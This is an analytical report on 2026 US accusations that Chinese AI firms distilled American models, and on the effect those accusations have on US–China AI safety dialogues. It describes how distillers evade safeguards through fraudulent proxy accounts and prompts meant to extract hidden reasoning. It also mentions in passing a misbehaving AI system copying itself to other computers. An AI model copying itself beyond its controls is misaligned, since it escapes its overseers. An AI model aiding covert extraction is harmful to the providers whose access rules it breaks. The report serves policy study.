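# US accusations of Chinese AI theft and their effect on US–China AI safety talks

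## What the United States accuses China of, and which talks are at stake

Since February 2026, American AI companies, the White House, members of Congress and three US security agencies have accused Chinese developers of copying American AI models. Many of the accusers now describe AI security mainly as protection against Chinese theft of American models and know-how. This view began in a few essays and company complaints and has since become government policy. In the same year, Washington and Beijing agreed to hold talks on advanced AI, while scientists and former officials from both countries continued unofficial meetings begun earlier. The allegations vary more than the word "theft" suggests, and whether they harm the talks depends partly on the specific allegation and partly on the specific talks.

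### Four kinds of theft

A trained AI model is a file of numbers, called weights, that hold what the model learned in training. Whoever copies the file has the model. Helen Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, said the file for one of today's leading models is likely to be several terabytes, which makes it hard but not impossible to steal. Toner heads a Georgetown University research centre on technology and security and sat on the board of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, until 2023. She pointed out that a thief who has the weights doesn't need the research team, the months of work or the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars that training costs. Companies therefore guard weights more closely than anything else. But her list of past thefts includes no weights, and the main American accusations of 2026 are not about stolen weights either.

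Know-how is easier to take, because an unpublished training method may fit into a sentence or two, and researchers often take it with them when they change employers. Employees can also take files. In January 2026 a federal jury convicted Linwei Ding, a Chinese national who had worked at Google, of taking large volumes of confidential material in 2022 and 2023. He was the first person convicted on AI-related charges under the Economic Espionage Act, and much of what he took concerned Google's AI chips rather than its models. Toner's other two examples are break-ins by outsiders, at OpenAI in 2023 and at the training-data supplier Mercor in spring 2026, and she ties neither to China.

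Chip smuggling differs from the other accusations because the buyer pays for the chips, so the offence is a breach of export law rather than theft. Since October 2022 the US government has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, and smugglers get round the rules by using front companies and third countries. According to The Next Web's *White House accuses China of industrial-scale AI model distillation*, prosecutors brought charges in March 2026 over an alleged $2.5 billion scheme to smuggle Nvidia chips to China through a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro. A month earlier, a senior US official had said that the government believed the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its latest model on smuggled Blackwell chips, Nvidia's fastest.

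The fourth kind, distillation, means training one model on the outputs of another, usually more capable, model. Nearly all the official accusations of 2026 are about distillation.

### How distillation works

In distillation, a developer puts questions to a stronger model, saves the answers, and trains a weaker model on them. This doesn't require a break-in, because the developer can use the same paid service as other customers. Google researchers developed an early form in 2015, and AI companies now routinely use it on their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. OpenAI offers its business customers tools for it. The US government calls it "adversarial distillation" when a developer distills a model without permission, through disguised or proxy accounts.

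American AI companies restrict access to their models from China, and their terms forbid customers from using the outputs to build competing models. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, by three US security agencies (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026), describes a grey market of resellers, known as "transfer stations", that get requests past these restrictions and make the requests hard to trace. Other intermediaries remove data that could identify the customer to the provider. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found one proxy network running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. Its operators mixed extraction requests with unrelated traffic and replaced banned accounts within hours.

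Next the engineers decide what to ask. They write prompts in bulk for a skill their own model lacks, such as debugging software, and feed the answers into training at several points. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, distinguishes four uses:

- The answers can serve as new training text.
- They can contain a chain of thought, the written intermediate steps by which a model reaches its answer. Providers usually hide these steps, and distillers try to coax them out.
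- The stronger model can clean errors and duplicates out of the weaker model's training data.
- It can act as examiner. In reinforcement learning a model attempts hard problems and earns a reward for success, and for a complicated task, such as moving a whole program into another programming language, only a very capable model can judge the attempt.

Anthropic's account of DeepSeek's activity fits the last of these best. Distillers start again when a better teacher appears. When Anthropic released a new model during a campaign by the Chinese company MiniMax, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. The teacher's weights stay on the American company's servers throughout, and the distiller ends up with a different model that has learned some of the teacher's skills.

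The public evidence is weakest on how much of the skill is transferred. Anthropic counted over 16 million exchanges by three Chinese companies. Nathan Lambert, an American researcher whom CNAS cites, estimates that these contained 150 to 400 billion tokens, the fragments of text that language models process. CNAS considers this amount very large because the research group Epoch AI puts the fine-tuning dataset for DeepSeek's R1 model at only 6.4 billion tokens. But MiniMax made over 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot AI 3.4 million and DeepSeek only about 150,000. At Lambert's rate, DeepSeek's share is 1.4 to 3.8 billion tokens, less than the R1 dataset. That covers only what Anthropic detected on its own service, and DeepSeek may have taken much more elsewhere.

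Some evidence comes from Chinese sources. Sunny Cheung (2026), in *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*, found academic and industry papers from 2024 to 2026 that describe distillation, including adversarial distillation, and CNAS quotes a Fudan University researcher who urged Chinese companies to end their "reliance on shortcuts". There is therefore little reason to doubt that distillation happens on a large scale, but its importance is disputed. In April, Toner thought it unlikely that distillation was the only or even the primary reason Chinese developers keep up. In September, the three agencies called it the "critical core" of those developers' model development. According to CNAS, measuring the effect would require training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. The agencies may know more than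 they have published, but Toner's caution looks better founded on the public record.

### The dispute over the word "theft"

In *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, Bahrad Sokhansanj (2026) considers what kind of property a distiller might be stealing and finds that none fits well. Copyright protects a model's code, which the distiller never sees, but not answers that a machine wrote without enough human authorship. Distilling does not in itself copy a patented method, and the AI companies have not claimed that it does.

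Trade secret law comes closest, but it covers only information that the owner makes reasonable efforts to keep secret, and a model's ordinary answers are available to anyone with an account. In *Compulife v. Newman*, though, a federal appeals court allowed a trade secret claim over the mass scraping of insurance quotes to proceed. Sokhansanj treats that case as the outer limit of such claims, since it involved a proprietary database and allegations of copied code.

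The remaining question is whether the distillers broke the law in how they gained access. Breaking a provider's terms of service is a breach of contract, but since the Supreme Court's 2021 ruling in *Van Buren v. United States* it does not, on its own, generally violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. Returning under a false identity after the provider has cut off access might violate it. On this reading, the distillers' clearest offence is using fraud to gain access, and Sokhansanj wants policy to target that rather than make model outputs a new form of property.

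Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*, an article of March 2026, takes the opposite view, calling the campaigns industrial-scale theft that deserves sanctions. But it concedes that nobody has settled whether extracted outputs can be trade secrets. It therefore prefers national security powers, which don't require the government to prove theft. Officials can add a company to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American technology, with only reasonable cause to believe that the company acts against US security or foreign policy interests.

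The trade secret claim would be much stronger if distillers had obtained the models' full hidden reasoning. Sokhansanj allowed that this would change the case, but wrote in July that there was no evidence of it. In September the three agencies listed the extraction of reasoning among the companies' tactics. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* describes the method. The distiller gives a finished answer back to the model and has it make up an account of how it got there. It is doubtful that such an account reproduces the hidden reasoning.

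The conduct of American companies also complicates the charge. Elon Musk testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent, and that AI companies generally do this to one another. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* notes that the accusers face lawsuits from authors, artists and media organisations over the material they trained on. CNAS avoids the first difficulty by reserving "adversarial" for extraction that benefits a foreign adversary or companies under its jurisdiction, so the same conduct by an American rival would not count.

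### How the accusation grew

The argument for securing AI laboratories against China predates the dispute over distillation. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays on the approach of human-level AI and its consequences. One chapter urged American laboratories to protect their model weights and research secrets, arguing that their security was so poor that they were in effect handing the most important of these to the Chinese Communist Party. He also warned that if the United States lost its lead to theft, it would have no time left to make very powerful systems safe.

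DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. It came close to OpenAI's best reasoning model of the time and reportedly cost about $6 million to train. David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. On 12 February 2026, OpenAI wrote to the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions. On 23 February, Anthropic reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for the 16 million exchanges.

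Congress took up the matter within two months. Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act on 15 April. At a House hearing the next day, Yusuf Mahmood described R1 as the product of a "distillation attack". The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill unanimously on 22 April. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, the executive branch would have 180 days to identify the foreign entities that had extracted American models. It would publish their names and decide whether to add them to the Entity List. The president could also freeze their property. After the committee vote, the bill still needed to pass the full House and the Senate and be signed by the president.

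On 23 April, three weeks before a planned summit in Beijing, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, issued memorandum NSTM-4. He accused foreign entities of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distill the most capable American AI models, known as frontier models. He said the government would share information with American companies, help them coordinate, develop defensive practices with them, and "explore a range of measures" against those responsible. He announced no sanctions and, as Defense One (2026) reported, named no company. The next day, a State Department cable did name companies, reportedly telling American diplomats to warn foreign counterparts about DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. The department also sent a formal message to Beijing, where a foreign ministry spokesman called the American claims groundless. In June President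 Trump signed a national security memorandum that, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster*, directs the military and intelligence agencies to protect frontier models from foreign theft while adopting them faster.

The July accusation was narrower and more threatening. Moonshot had released Kimi K3, an open-weight model, which anyone may download and modify. The administration accused the company of copying Anthropic's Fable model by distillation. Kratsios defended distillation in general, calling it vital to open models, and condemned only the large-scale, covert kind. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that for covert, industrial-scale attacks "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table". Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* reports two details that seem at odds with the alarm. OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman thought it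 was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had drawn on OpenAI's. A joint test by the British and American government AI institutes also found Kimi K3's cyber capabilities significantly below those of other frontier models.

On 8 September the NSA, CISA and FBI published their advisory. They named six companies, adding Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the earlier three, and listed the American models that most of them had used. They wrote that Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 on significant amounts of data from Claude Fable 5. They also called DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it left out the value of the distilled data.

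The accusations are impressively detailed, but some of the dates don't seem to fit. The agencies say DeepSeek distilled GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 a month later, long after R1's release. Either that part of the list concerns later versions of R1 and V3, or it contains mistakes.

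The official US wording on Beijing's role hardened between April and September. In the passages of NSTM-4 that journalists and analysts have quoted, Kratsios blamed entities "principally based in China" and did not say that the Chinese government endorsed the campaigns or knew of them. Much of the press immediately dropped the distinction. Lisa Eadicicco's article for CNN was titled *White House accuses China of copying American AI models in 'industrial-scale' campaign* (2026), and the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) described distillation as "cracking into" American networks, which it does not involve. In September the agencies went further than Kratsios had in those passages, writing that the companies had acted "likely with Chinese government awareness", though this wording does not allege that the government directed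 them.

### What the accusers want

The companies have a commercial interest. They spend billions on training and recoup this through subscriptions and paid access, which works only if nobody offers something similar for much less. Moonshot does roughly that, and American firms increasingly choose cheap models like Kimi. Sokhansanj accepts that mass distillation calls for a response but warns that new property rights in model outputs would protect the AI companies more than the public.

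Officials and security analysts are concerned about China's military power. US export controls rest on the idea that China lacks computing power, and distillation lets a Chinese developer benefit from computing done in American data centres. Other companies can then distill that developer's models. The March article in Just Security cites dozens of procurement contracts by China's armed forces for systems built on DeepSeek models. A legal transfer of the same capabilities would worry these officials and analysts just as much, so their argument does not depend on whether distillation is theft.

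Industry and government also make a safety argument against distillation. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from an association of leading AI companies, warns that a copied model may have the abilities of the original without its safeguards. Kratsios likewise wrote that distillers can strip out security protocols. Eadicicco reports that he also raised a different concern, that distillers can undo the mechanisms that keep a model "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking". The safety danger is plausible but largely unmeasured. Sokhansanj proposes that the government's AI testing centre investigate whether distillation passes on dangerous abilities, and whether open-weight models already give the same help to anyone who wants it.

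People who worry about AI safety often want secure laboratories whatever China does. Criminals can steal weights as well as states can, a stolen model runs without its maker's monitoring, and controls that keep thieves out also make it harder for a misbehaving system to copy itself to other computers. The fear of Chinese theft gets them attention in Washington that these reasons may not. But an argument for securing laboratories can easily become an argument for keeping the public and the government out of them too. Toner, testifying at a Senate hearing titled "Stealth Stealing", spent several pages of her testimony on disclosure of test results, protection for whistleblowers and oversight of AI systems that help build their successors. She told the senators that companies must not use intellectual property as an excuse for withholding information about risks.

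### The talks

Diplomats sort such meetings into tracks by who takes part. Track I covers talks between governments. It includes the US–China AI dialogue agreed in 2026, which Washington calls the Super Intelligence Dialogue and Beijing calls the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. It also includes the incident channel, a direct line for reporting serious AI incidents, which the two governments agreed in September to set up. Officials on this track speak for their states, and an accusation by one government reaches the other directly, as the State Department's message did in April.

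Track II meetings include only non-officials, such as scientists, policy scholars, company researchers, and retired diplomats and officers. Because the participants cannot make binding commitments, they are free to discuss matters that governments are not ready to discuss. These meetings have produced joint statements on red lines, which are uses or behaviours of AI that the signatories agree nobody should allow. Track 1.5 falls between official talks and Track II. Serving officials attend in a private capacity alongside the experts, so a government can hear or test an idea without officially endorsing it.

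The accused companies matter to all three tracks because they build the Chinese models whose safety is under discussion. Z.AI has been on the Entity List since January 2025 under its earlier name, Zhipu. The March article in Just Security proposes adding DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, with a narrow exemption for AI safety and risk dialogues so that the listing does not accidentally cut off legitimate safety work.

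## How accusations of theft could harm talks, or help them

With an exemption for safety dialogues, an Entity List designation would not legally block a meeting, but Chinese officials could still draw conclusions about American motives, and scientists could still decide that attending might hurt their careers. Accusations of theft could damage talks by changing what Beijing believes, by leading to sanctions that Beijing then responds to, by making cooperation risky for the people involved, and by making both sides afraid to share details. They could also help if Washington offers to drop threatened penalties in exchange for a deal, or if better security gives American officials less reason to fear talking.

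### Suspicion said aloud

In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the American political scientist Jervis used Rousseau's story of a stag hunt to explain the basic problem. Several hunters will all eat well if they trap a stag together, but if one leaves to chase a rabbit, the others get nothing. All of them prefer stag, yet each will stay at his post only if he expects the others to stay. Jervis pointed out that a hunter who voices doubts about the others makes them fear that he is about to leave. That makes them more likely to leave first, which gives him more reason to go. The hunt can fail this way even if nobody meant to abandon it.

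States also face the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make other states less safe. A person can bar their windows without threatening the neighbours, but a navy strong enough to protect its own country's shipping can also raid other countries' coasts, whatever its government intends. *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, a later article on Jervis's work, describes a spiral in which states that want only security drive each other into competition.

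Governments make the spiral worse when they can't imagine that they frighten anyone. Jervis's example is a 1949 Senate hearing on the NATO treaty, where Secretary of State Dean Acheson said that any nation that felt threatened by the treaty should remember that "The guilty flee when no man pursueth." By that reasoning, a Soviet protest proved Soviet aggression. An American official who takes Beijing's denials of distillation as confirmation reasons the same way, although there is good independent evidence that Chinese companies distill.

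AI may make the dilemma worse. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that nobody can count AI capability the way they count planes or missiles, so rival governments are likely to disagree about who is ahead. Some writers also think the first country to build an AI far more capable than people could dominate the world. A government that believes this will find a rival's lead very hard to tolerate.

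The stag hunt comparison assumes that both sides would rather cooperate. If Chinese leaders would prefer to use talks to slow the United States down while their companies keep copying American models, the situation is closer to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does best by exploiting the other. In that case, an accusation would not ruin any real chance of cooperation. Jervis recognized the danger of misjudging the other side's aims. British leaders in the 1930s thought Hitler had limited grievances and tried to conciliate him, a policy that Jervis said "helped destroy Europe". People often disagree about theft accusations because they disagree about what China wants.

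### How Beijing reads a safety proposal

Accusations of theft could harm talks most directly by leading Beijing to see American safety proposals as a means of containing China. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times in May 2026 that the Chinese naturally see any American initiative to limit a capability "as being a trap". He was talking about proposed limits in general, though people often cite remarks like this against the theft accusations. Accusations might deepen the suspicion he described, but he didn't claim that they had created it. His remark is also an American's account of Chinese thinking. Sullivan (2026) nonetheless argued in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* that neither country can afford to race ahead without engaging the other on the dangers.

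There are some signs of this suspicion in China. In *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat, mentions a recent opinion article in Chinese state media that accused the United States of conflating AI safety with a geopolitical blockade. He adds that Beijing may see ambitious American proposals, such as a pause in AI training, as a covert way to contain China's rise.

The Chinese suspicion that safety and containment go together has some basis. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official at the Council on Foreign Relations, wants safety agreements that "would likely place some constraints on China's development of AI", as quoted in Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. In return, he would accept "modest constraints" on American capabilities. A Chinese official who reads this could form the suspicion even without a theft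 accusation. The accusation adds to it by implying that Americans regard part of China's progress as illegitimate and would think it fair to slow it down.

An invented example shows how this reasoning works. Its numbers are illustrative and don't come from any measurement. Suppose Chinese officials think there is a 50% chance that an American safety proposal is sincere and a 50% chance that it is meant to contain China. Washington then accuses Chinese companies of theft. A sincere government might well do this, with a probability of 0.6, but a government bent on containment would be likelier to, with a probability of 0.9. Bayes' rule gives the new belief in sincerity:

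(0.5 × 0.6) ÷ (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.30 ÷ 0.75 = 40%

The table repeats the calculation for two other American actions.

| What Washington does | Probability if sincere | Probability if containing | Belief in sincerity afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuses Chinese companies of theft | 0.6 | 0.9 | 40% |
| Accuses them and imposes sanctions | 0.2 | 0.7 | about 22% |
| Adopts a security rule that names no country | equal | equal | 50% |

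The effect of each action depends only on the ratio between the probability that a sincere government would take it and the probability that an insincere one would. Sanctions do more damage than words here because a sincere government would seldom impose them just when it wanted a safety deal. The rule that names no country has no effect because both kinds of government would be equally likely to adopt it.

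With these numbers, a government that makes an accusation but imposes no sanctions could end up more trusted than it was before. If the accusations with sanctions are a subset of all accusations, a sincere government accuses without sanctions with a probability of 0.4, and a containing one with a probability of 0.2. Chinese officials' belief that the government is sincere falls to 40% while they don't know whether sanctions will follow, then rises to 67% once they are sure that none will.

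The example leaves out most of what makes the real case difficult, including whether the accusation is true. Chinese officials who know that their companies distilled on a large scale would expect even a sincere American government to complain. The probability they assign to a sincere government making the accusation would rise from 0.6 towards 0.9, and they would learn little from it. A false or inflated accusation would do more harm. The effect also depends on how much Beijing trusts Washington to begin with. If it sees only a 20% chance that Washington is sincere, an accusation lowers this to 14%, so a very suspicious government has little trust to lose.

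Both explanations can also be true at once, since an American government can fear an AI disaster and want to hold China back. The example also doesn't show how much trust a negotiation needs. If Beijing would gain four times as much from a sincere deal as it would lose from a trap, talking is worthwhile whenever it thinks the chance of sincerity is above 20%, so even 22% is enough.

### Retaliation, reputations and leaks

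Sanctions can wreck talks even if the Chinese government fully trusts American motives, because it might still feel bound to respond to an attack on its leading companies. In July 2026, after the accusation against Moonshot, the consultant Paul Triolo told Reuters, in a report carried by CTV News, that retaliation could "scuttle both the AI dialog and the September 24 meeting" between the two presidents. He said this depended on how many companies Washington targeted and how it punished them, so he was warning about the punishment, though he could easily be quoted as warning about the accusation.

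According to the same report, Beijing was considering whether to restrict foreigners' access to Chinese models. That would hurt American companies, since these models handle about 60% of the text they process through OpenRouter, a service offering many companies' models. Cancelling a meeting is an easier way to retaliate. Kimmel recalls that China suspended military, law enforcement and climate talks after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in 2022. Official dialogues are the most vulnerable to this kind of retaliation, because a government can simply decide to cancel them.

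Unofficial dialogues depend more on individuals, who may suffer for taking part. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes a panel on Capitol Hill in spring 2026 at which Senator Bernie Sanders appeared with two Chinese scientists and called for more international cooperation on AI regulation. Conservatives attacked him for "schmoozing" with Chinese officials. The head of the American Edge Project, a Meta-funded advocacy group, claimed that Sanders was walking into a Chinese propaganda campaign.

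Chinese advocates of safety have a similar problem. According to the researcher Samm Sacks, a Chinese participant at a meeting in Shanghai in summer 2025 said the new American AI Action Plan made it very hard for people in China to argue for safeguards. The plan's first line declares a race for global dominance. In both cases the problem came from talk of rivalry, without any accusation of theft. A theft accusation probably adds to the problem, since meeting a suspected thief looks worse than meeting a competitor, but neither case shows this.

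The last way accusations could harm talks is by making people afraid of leaks. A useful safety discussion needs details, such as how a test works, which attacks get past a safeguard, or what went wrong in an incident. Some of that information could also help a competitor or an attacker, and people who have just heard the other side accused of theft will hesitate to share it. The meetings might continue as scheduled but cover only general principles.

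Direct evidence for this route is limited, and some of it suggests Chinese rather than American caution. Kimmel finds Beijing reluctant to offer the transparency that arms control requires. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites a Reuters report that China told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States because of security concerns.

Kimmel also asked seven former American officials to rate twelve possible topics for government talks. They gave only two a better than even chance of meaningful progress: nuclear risk, and using new AI models to fix flaws in open-source software. He says the software work would require close cooperation, so officials who were concerned mainly about leakage would probably have rated it among the least feasible topics. With only seven respondents, this is at best weak evidence that fear of leakage did not govern their judgement.

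Empty agreements can have another cause. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that the language of an AI arms race reduces international initiatives to "toothless statements of principle" because governments won't accept rules that might slow their own companies. A vague joint statement is equally consistent with that explanation and with fear of leakage.

### Leverage and confidence

Some people favour pressure because they expect Beijing to give nothing without it. McGuire predicts in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that China won't negotiate in good faith on AI safety, and recommends a narrow dialogue with "maximum pressure" on export controls. The Los Angeles Times describes a related American grievance that Beijing presented itself as the weaker party in earlier negotiations, including those on China's entry into the World Trade Organization, and won concessions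 that Washington later regretted.

Washington can use pressure on China to bargain if it is willing to lift that pressure. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, discusses one such bargain, called "chips for safety", in which the United States eases its controls on advanced chips in return for stronger Chinese safety commitments. Washington might use an accusation of theft similarly, for instance by holding back a designation if a company stopped using proxy accounts and published its safety tests.

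According to Jervis, a threat succeeds only if a breakdown is the worst outcome for the other side. Otherwise the other side can refuse to cooperate, and in time it is likely to conclude that the state making threats is aggressive. It isn't clear that a breakdown of safety talks would hurt Beijing much. Sullivan recalled that Chinese officials found American concern about extreme risks rather abstract, and Kimmel reports that American hawks think long, fruitless talks suit China. A threat to withhold chips has more force, because leading Chinese developers admit that a shortage of computing power holds them back. Accusing Chinese companies of theft doesn't add much to that force, and it may make a bargain harder to defend at home, because an American president can trade away a tariff more easily than he can forgive what he has called a crime.

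Better security might also help talks by reducing the fear of being exploited, which Jervis thought drives the security dilemma more than anything else. A state that would lose little by being cheated can wait and see what the other side does. If the United States agreed to slow its AI development, it could lose its lead to Chinese spies who copied its best model, but guarding the weights well would make that risk much smaller. On this argument, both hawks and people who want negotiations to succeed should want laboratories secured before negotiations begin. Accusations of theft contribute only if they persuade officials and companies to pay for that security. Guarding weights also does little against distillation.

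Jervis argued that the security dilemma almost disappears when states can defend themselves with means that are useless for attack. Guarding a server is close to building a fort, since it takes nothing from China, while chip controls restrict what China can build for itself. But defenses can also help an aggressor. As Jervis wrote, "Criminals as well as policemen can use bulletproof vests." Winston Churchill reported that the German foreign minister said in 1936 that once fortifications kept France out of Germany, the countries of Central Europe would change their foreign policies. Secure American laboratories could likewise worry Beijing, particularly if they also kept out foreign observers and nobody outside could judge how fast work was moving.

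### The argument over race rhetoric

Researchers have written much more about the language of an AI race than about the language of theft. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) treated race rhetoric as a danger separate from the race itself. In 2025, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke argued in The Wire China that China wasn't racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. They wrote that China's leaders wanted AI mainly for economic growth, and that there was no sign of a huge state project like the one that built the atomic bomb. They concluded that the story of a winner-takes-all race "hamstrings" global cooperation and helps American companies resist regulation.

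The more worrying claim is that such stories bring about the race they describe. Transformer quotes Ó hÉigeartaigh calling the race for a decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction" that could become a self-fulfilling prophecy. Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* reports the same concern from a collection of essays published at Cambridge University in 2026, whose contributors think the race story is powerful more because it fulfils itself than because it is accurate. Rendall and colleagues similarly judge that China doesn't yet appear determined to race, and want Washington to avoid provoking it.

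Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under Biden, disputes this picture of China. He told the Los Angeles Times that China hadn't chosen to fall behind, that Chinese technologists follow American AI closely, and that some have despaired of catching up for lack of computing power. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have said they want to build AGI. If Remler is right, Chinese restraint reflects a shortage of chips, and milder American language wouldn't preserve that restraint for long.

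Rhetoric may also matter less than this literature implies, because Chinese planners can see the competition in American spending on data centres and limits on chip sales, regardless of how a White House document opens. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh acknowledged that the rhetoric partly reflects real changes in strategy.

The arguments against race rhetoric apply only partly to theft accusations. The theft story presents China as a follower that copies, rather than as the near-equal rival for supremacy in the race story. A Chinese company that only wants cheap, useful products still has good reason to distill a better model, so evidence that Beijing isn't pursuing AGI doesn't rebut the accusation. Theft accusations also concern particular acts, which investigators can check and companies can stop, whereas a government can hardly prove that it has no secret wish to dominate the world. A narrow accusation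 should therefore be easier to tolerate than the race story. But it still calls the other side a criminal, and a broad accusation against Chinese AI as a whole is just as insulting and, because it is vague, harder to check.

### Words, measures and actual theft

It is hard to tell which of these routes is at work, because accusations usually come alongside other actions. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke blame the race narrative for weakening cooperation, but they also list several American measures that could have weakened it on their own. The United States put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on the Entity List, and the international network of government AI safety institutes left out Chinese institutions. In July 2026, Beijing faced the accusation against Moonshot, a threat of sanctions, an investigation into illegal access to chips and reports of possible restrictions on Chinese open-weight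 models at about the same time.

Actual theft also makes the effect of accusations harder to judge. If a Chinese company copies American models, American officials will complain and will also become less willing to share information. Talks may then go badly soon after the complaint, although they would have gone just as badly without it. Governments also choose when to accuse. They may stay silent before a summit they want to succeed, or speak up after they have given up on talks, and either habit would make accusations look more harmful than they are.

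The routes do leave different traces, however.

| Route | What should follow if it operates | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing infers containment | After an accusation without sanctions, Chinese officials cite it when rejecting limits on AI, but still accept exchanges that limit nothing | They raise the same objections in the same terms before and after |
| Retaliation | Countermeasures follow sanctions, grow with the number of companies hit, and end when Washington lifts them | Beijing cancels talks over words alone, or ignores sanctions |
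| Price at home | Experts withdraw or ask to stay unnamed while the two governments keep talking | Prominent people go on attending and signing |
| Fear of leakage | Meetings continue without engineers, test results or details of incidents | Technical exchange grows during a dispute over theft |
| Leverage | Beijing offers something specific after a threat, and Washington eases the pressure | Beijing had already made the offer, or the pressure stays |
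| Confidence from security | American officials accept wider talks after security improves and give that as a reason | Security improves and they still refuse |

The US–China talks in Geneva in May 2024 come close to showing the effect of American chip controls separately from that of theft accusations. The controls had been in force for a year and a half, but the public campaign against Chinese distillation hadn't begun. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese sent foreign policy experts who wanted the controls lifted. The controls seem to have been enough to derail that discussion without any accusation of theft.

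Kratsios's memorandum of April 2026 is the opposite case, an accusation without sanctions. Three weeks later, during President Trump's visit to China, the two presidents agreed to set up a government dialogue on AI. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* describes this as a promise to end a two-year freeze. An accusation alone evidently need not stop governments from agreeing to meet. But officials told the Los Angeles Times that they had returned to the subject out of shared alarm over Mythos, a new Anthropic model with an exceptional ability to break into computer systems. Without that alarm, the accusation might have done more to hinder talks.

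## What Chinese officials have said in reply

China's foreign ministry responded to the White House's April memorandum within a day. When a Bloomberg reporter asked about the accusation on 24 April, the ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, called the allegations "groundless" and "deliberate attacks on China's development and progress in the AI industry", according to the ministry's English transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on April 24, 2026*. He urged Washington to stop containing Chinese science and technology and to choose exchange and cooperation instead. His three-sentence reply didn't mention distillation, any company or AI safety.

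### The commerce ministry's defence of distillation

The commerce ministry joined the argument on 27 July, after Bessent had threatened sanctions, when a spokesperson answered a question about the American threats. CSET, the Georgetown centre that Toner heads, translated the answer the same day under the title *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States* (2026), and describes it as the Chinese government's first direct response to the accusation against Moonshot.

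CSET's introduction notes that the ministry appears to contradict itself by flatly rejecting the idea that Chinese companies distilled American models while arguing that distillation is widespread in both countries. The statement itself is more careful. The spokesperson objected that Washington had accused Chinese companies of "relying on" distillation and of stealing intellectual property, without evidence or legal backing, but never quite said that no Chinese company has trained a model on American outputs. The spokesperson also accused Washington of a double standard, which makes little sense unless both sides do the same thing.

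The first of the spokesperson's three arguments was that Chinese models come out very soon after American ones and that some already lead the world, for instance in coding the visible parts of websites. This proves little, because a distiller can start work almost as soon as a new model appears, as MiniMax did, and a company that leads in one skill can still copy another skill.

The second argument was that many American companies have distilled Chinese models. The spokesperson introduced this with "as we understand it" and named no companies. The claim may well be true, but anyone can download an open-weight Chinese model and train on its answers without opening a false account. The ministry didn't respond to Kratsios's distinction between ordinary and covert distillation.

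The third was that American businesses opposed sanctions. According to the ministry, nearly 200 American startups had signed a letter urging their government not to cut off access to Chinese open models. AFP's *China says US accusations of AI theft are 'groundless'* (2026) puts the number in the dozens. Either way, the letter shows that sanctions would be costly for some American companies. That is a good reason for Washington to hesitate, but it isn't evidence about what Moonshot did.

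The advisory by the three American security agencies drew two replies on 9 September, the day after it appeared. In one, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on September 9, 2026*, Mao attributed China's progress to "greater self-reliance and strength in science and technology" and its commitment to open cooperation. She asked the United States to "stop leveling false allegations to smear China" and said the two countries, as major powers in AI, should cooperate more.

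The commerce ministry's reply was longer and put more weight on defending distillation. In *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), the state news agency Xinhua reported that a spokesperson called distillation "a common practice for mutual learning among AI models" and a neutral technique that American companies use too. The spokesperson accused the United States of smearing a normal practice as aggression to keep a monopoly on computing power and data. AFP quotes the ministry calling the crackdown "a pretext to achieve industrial monopoly".

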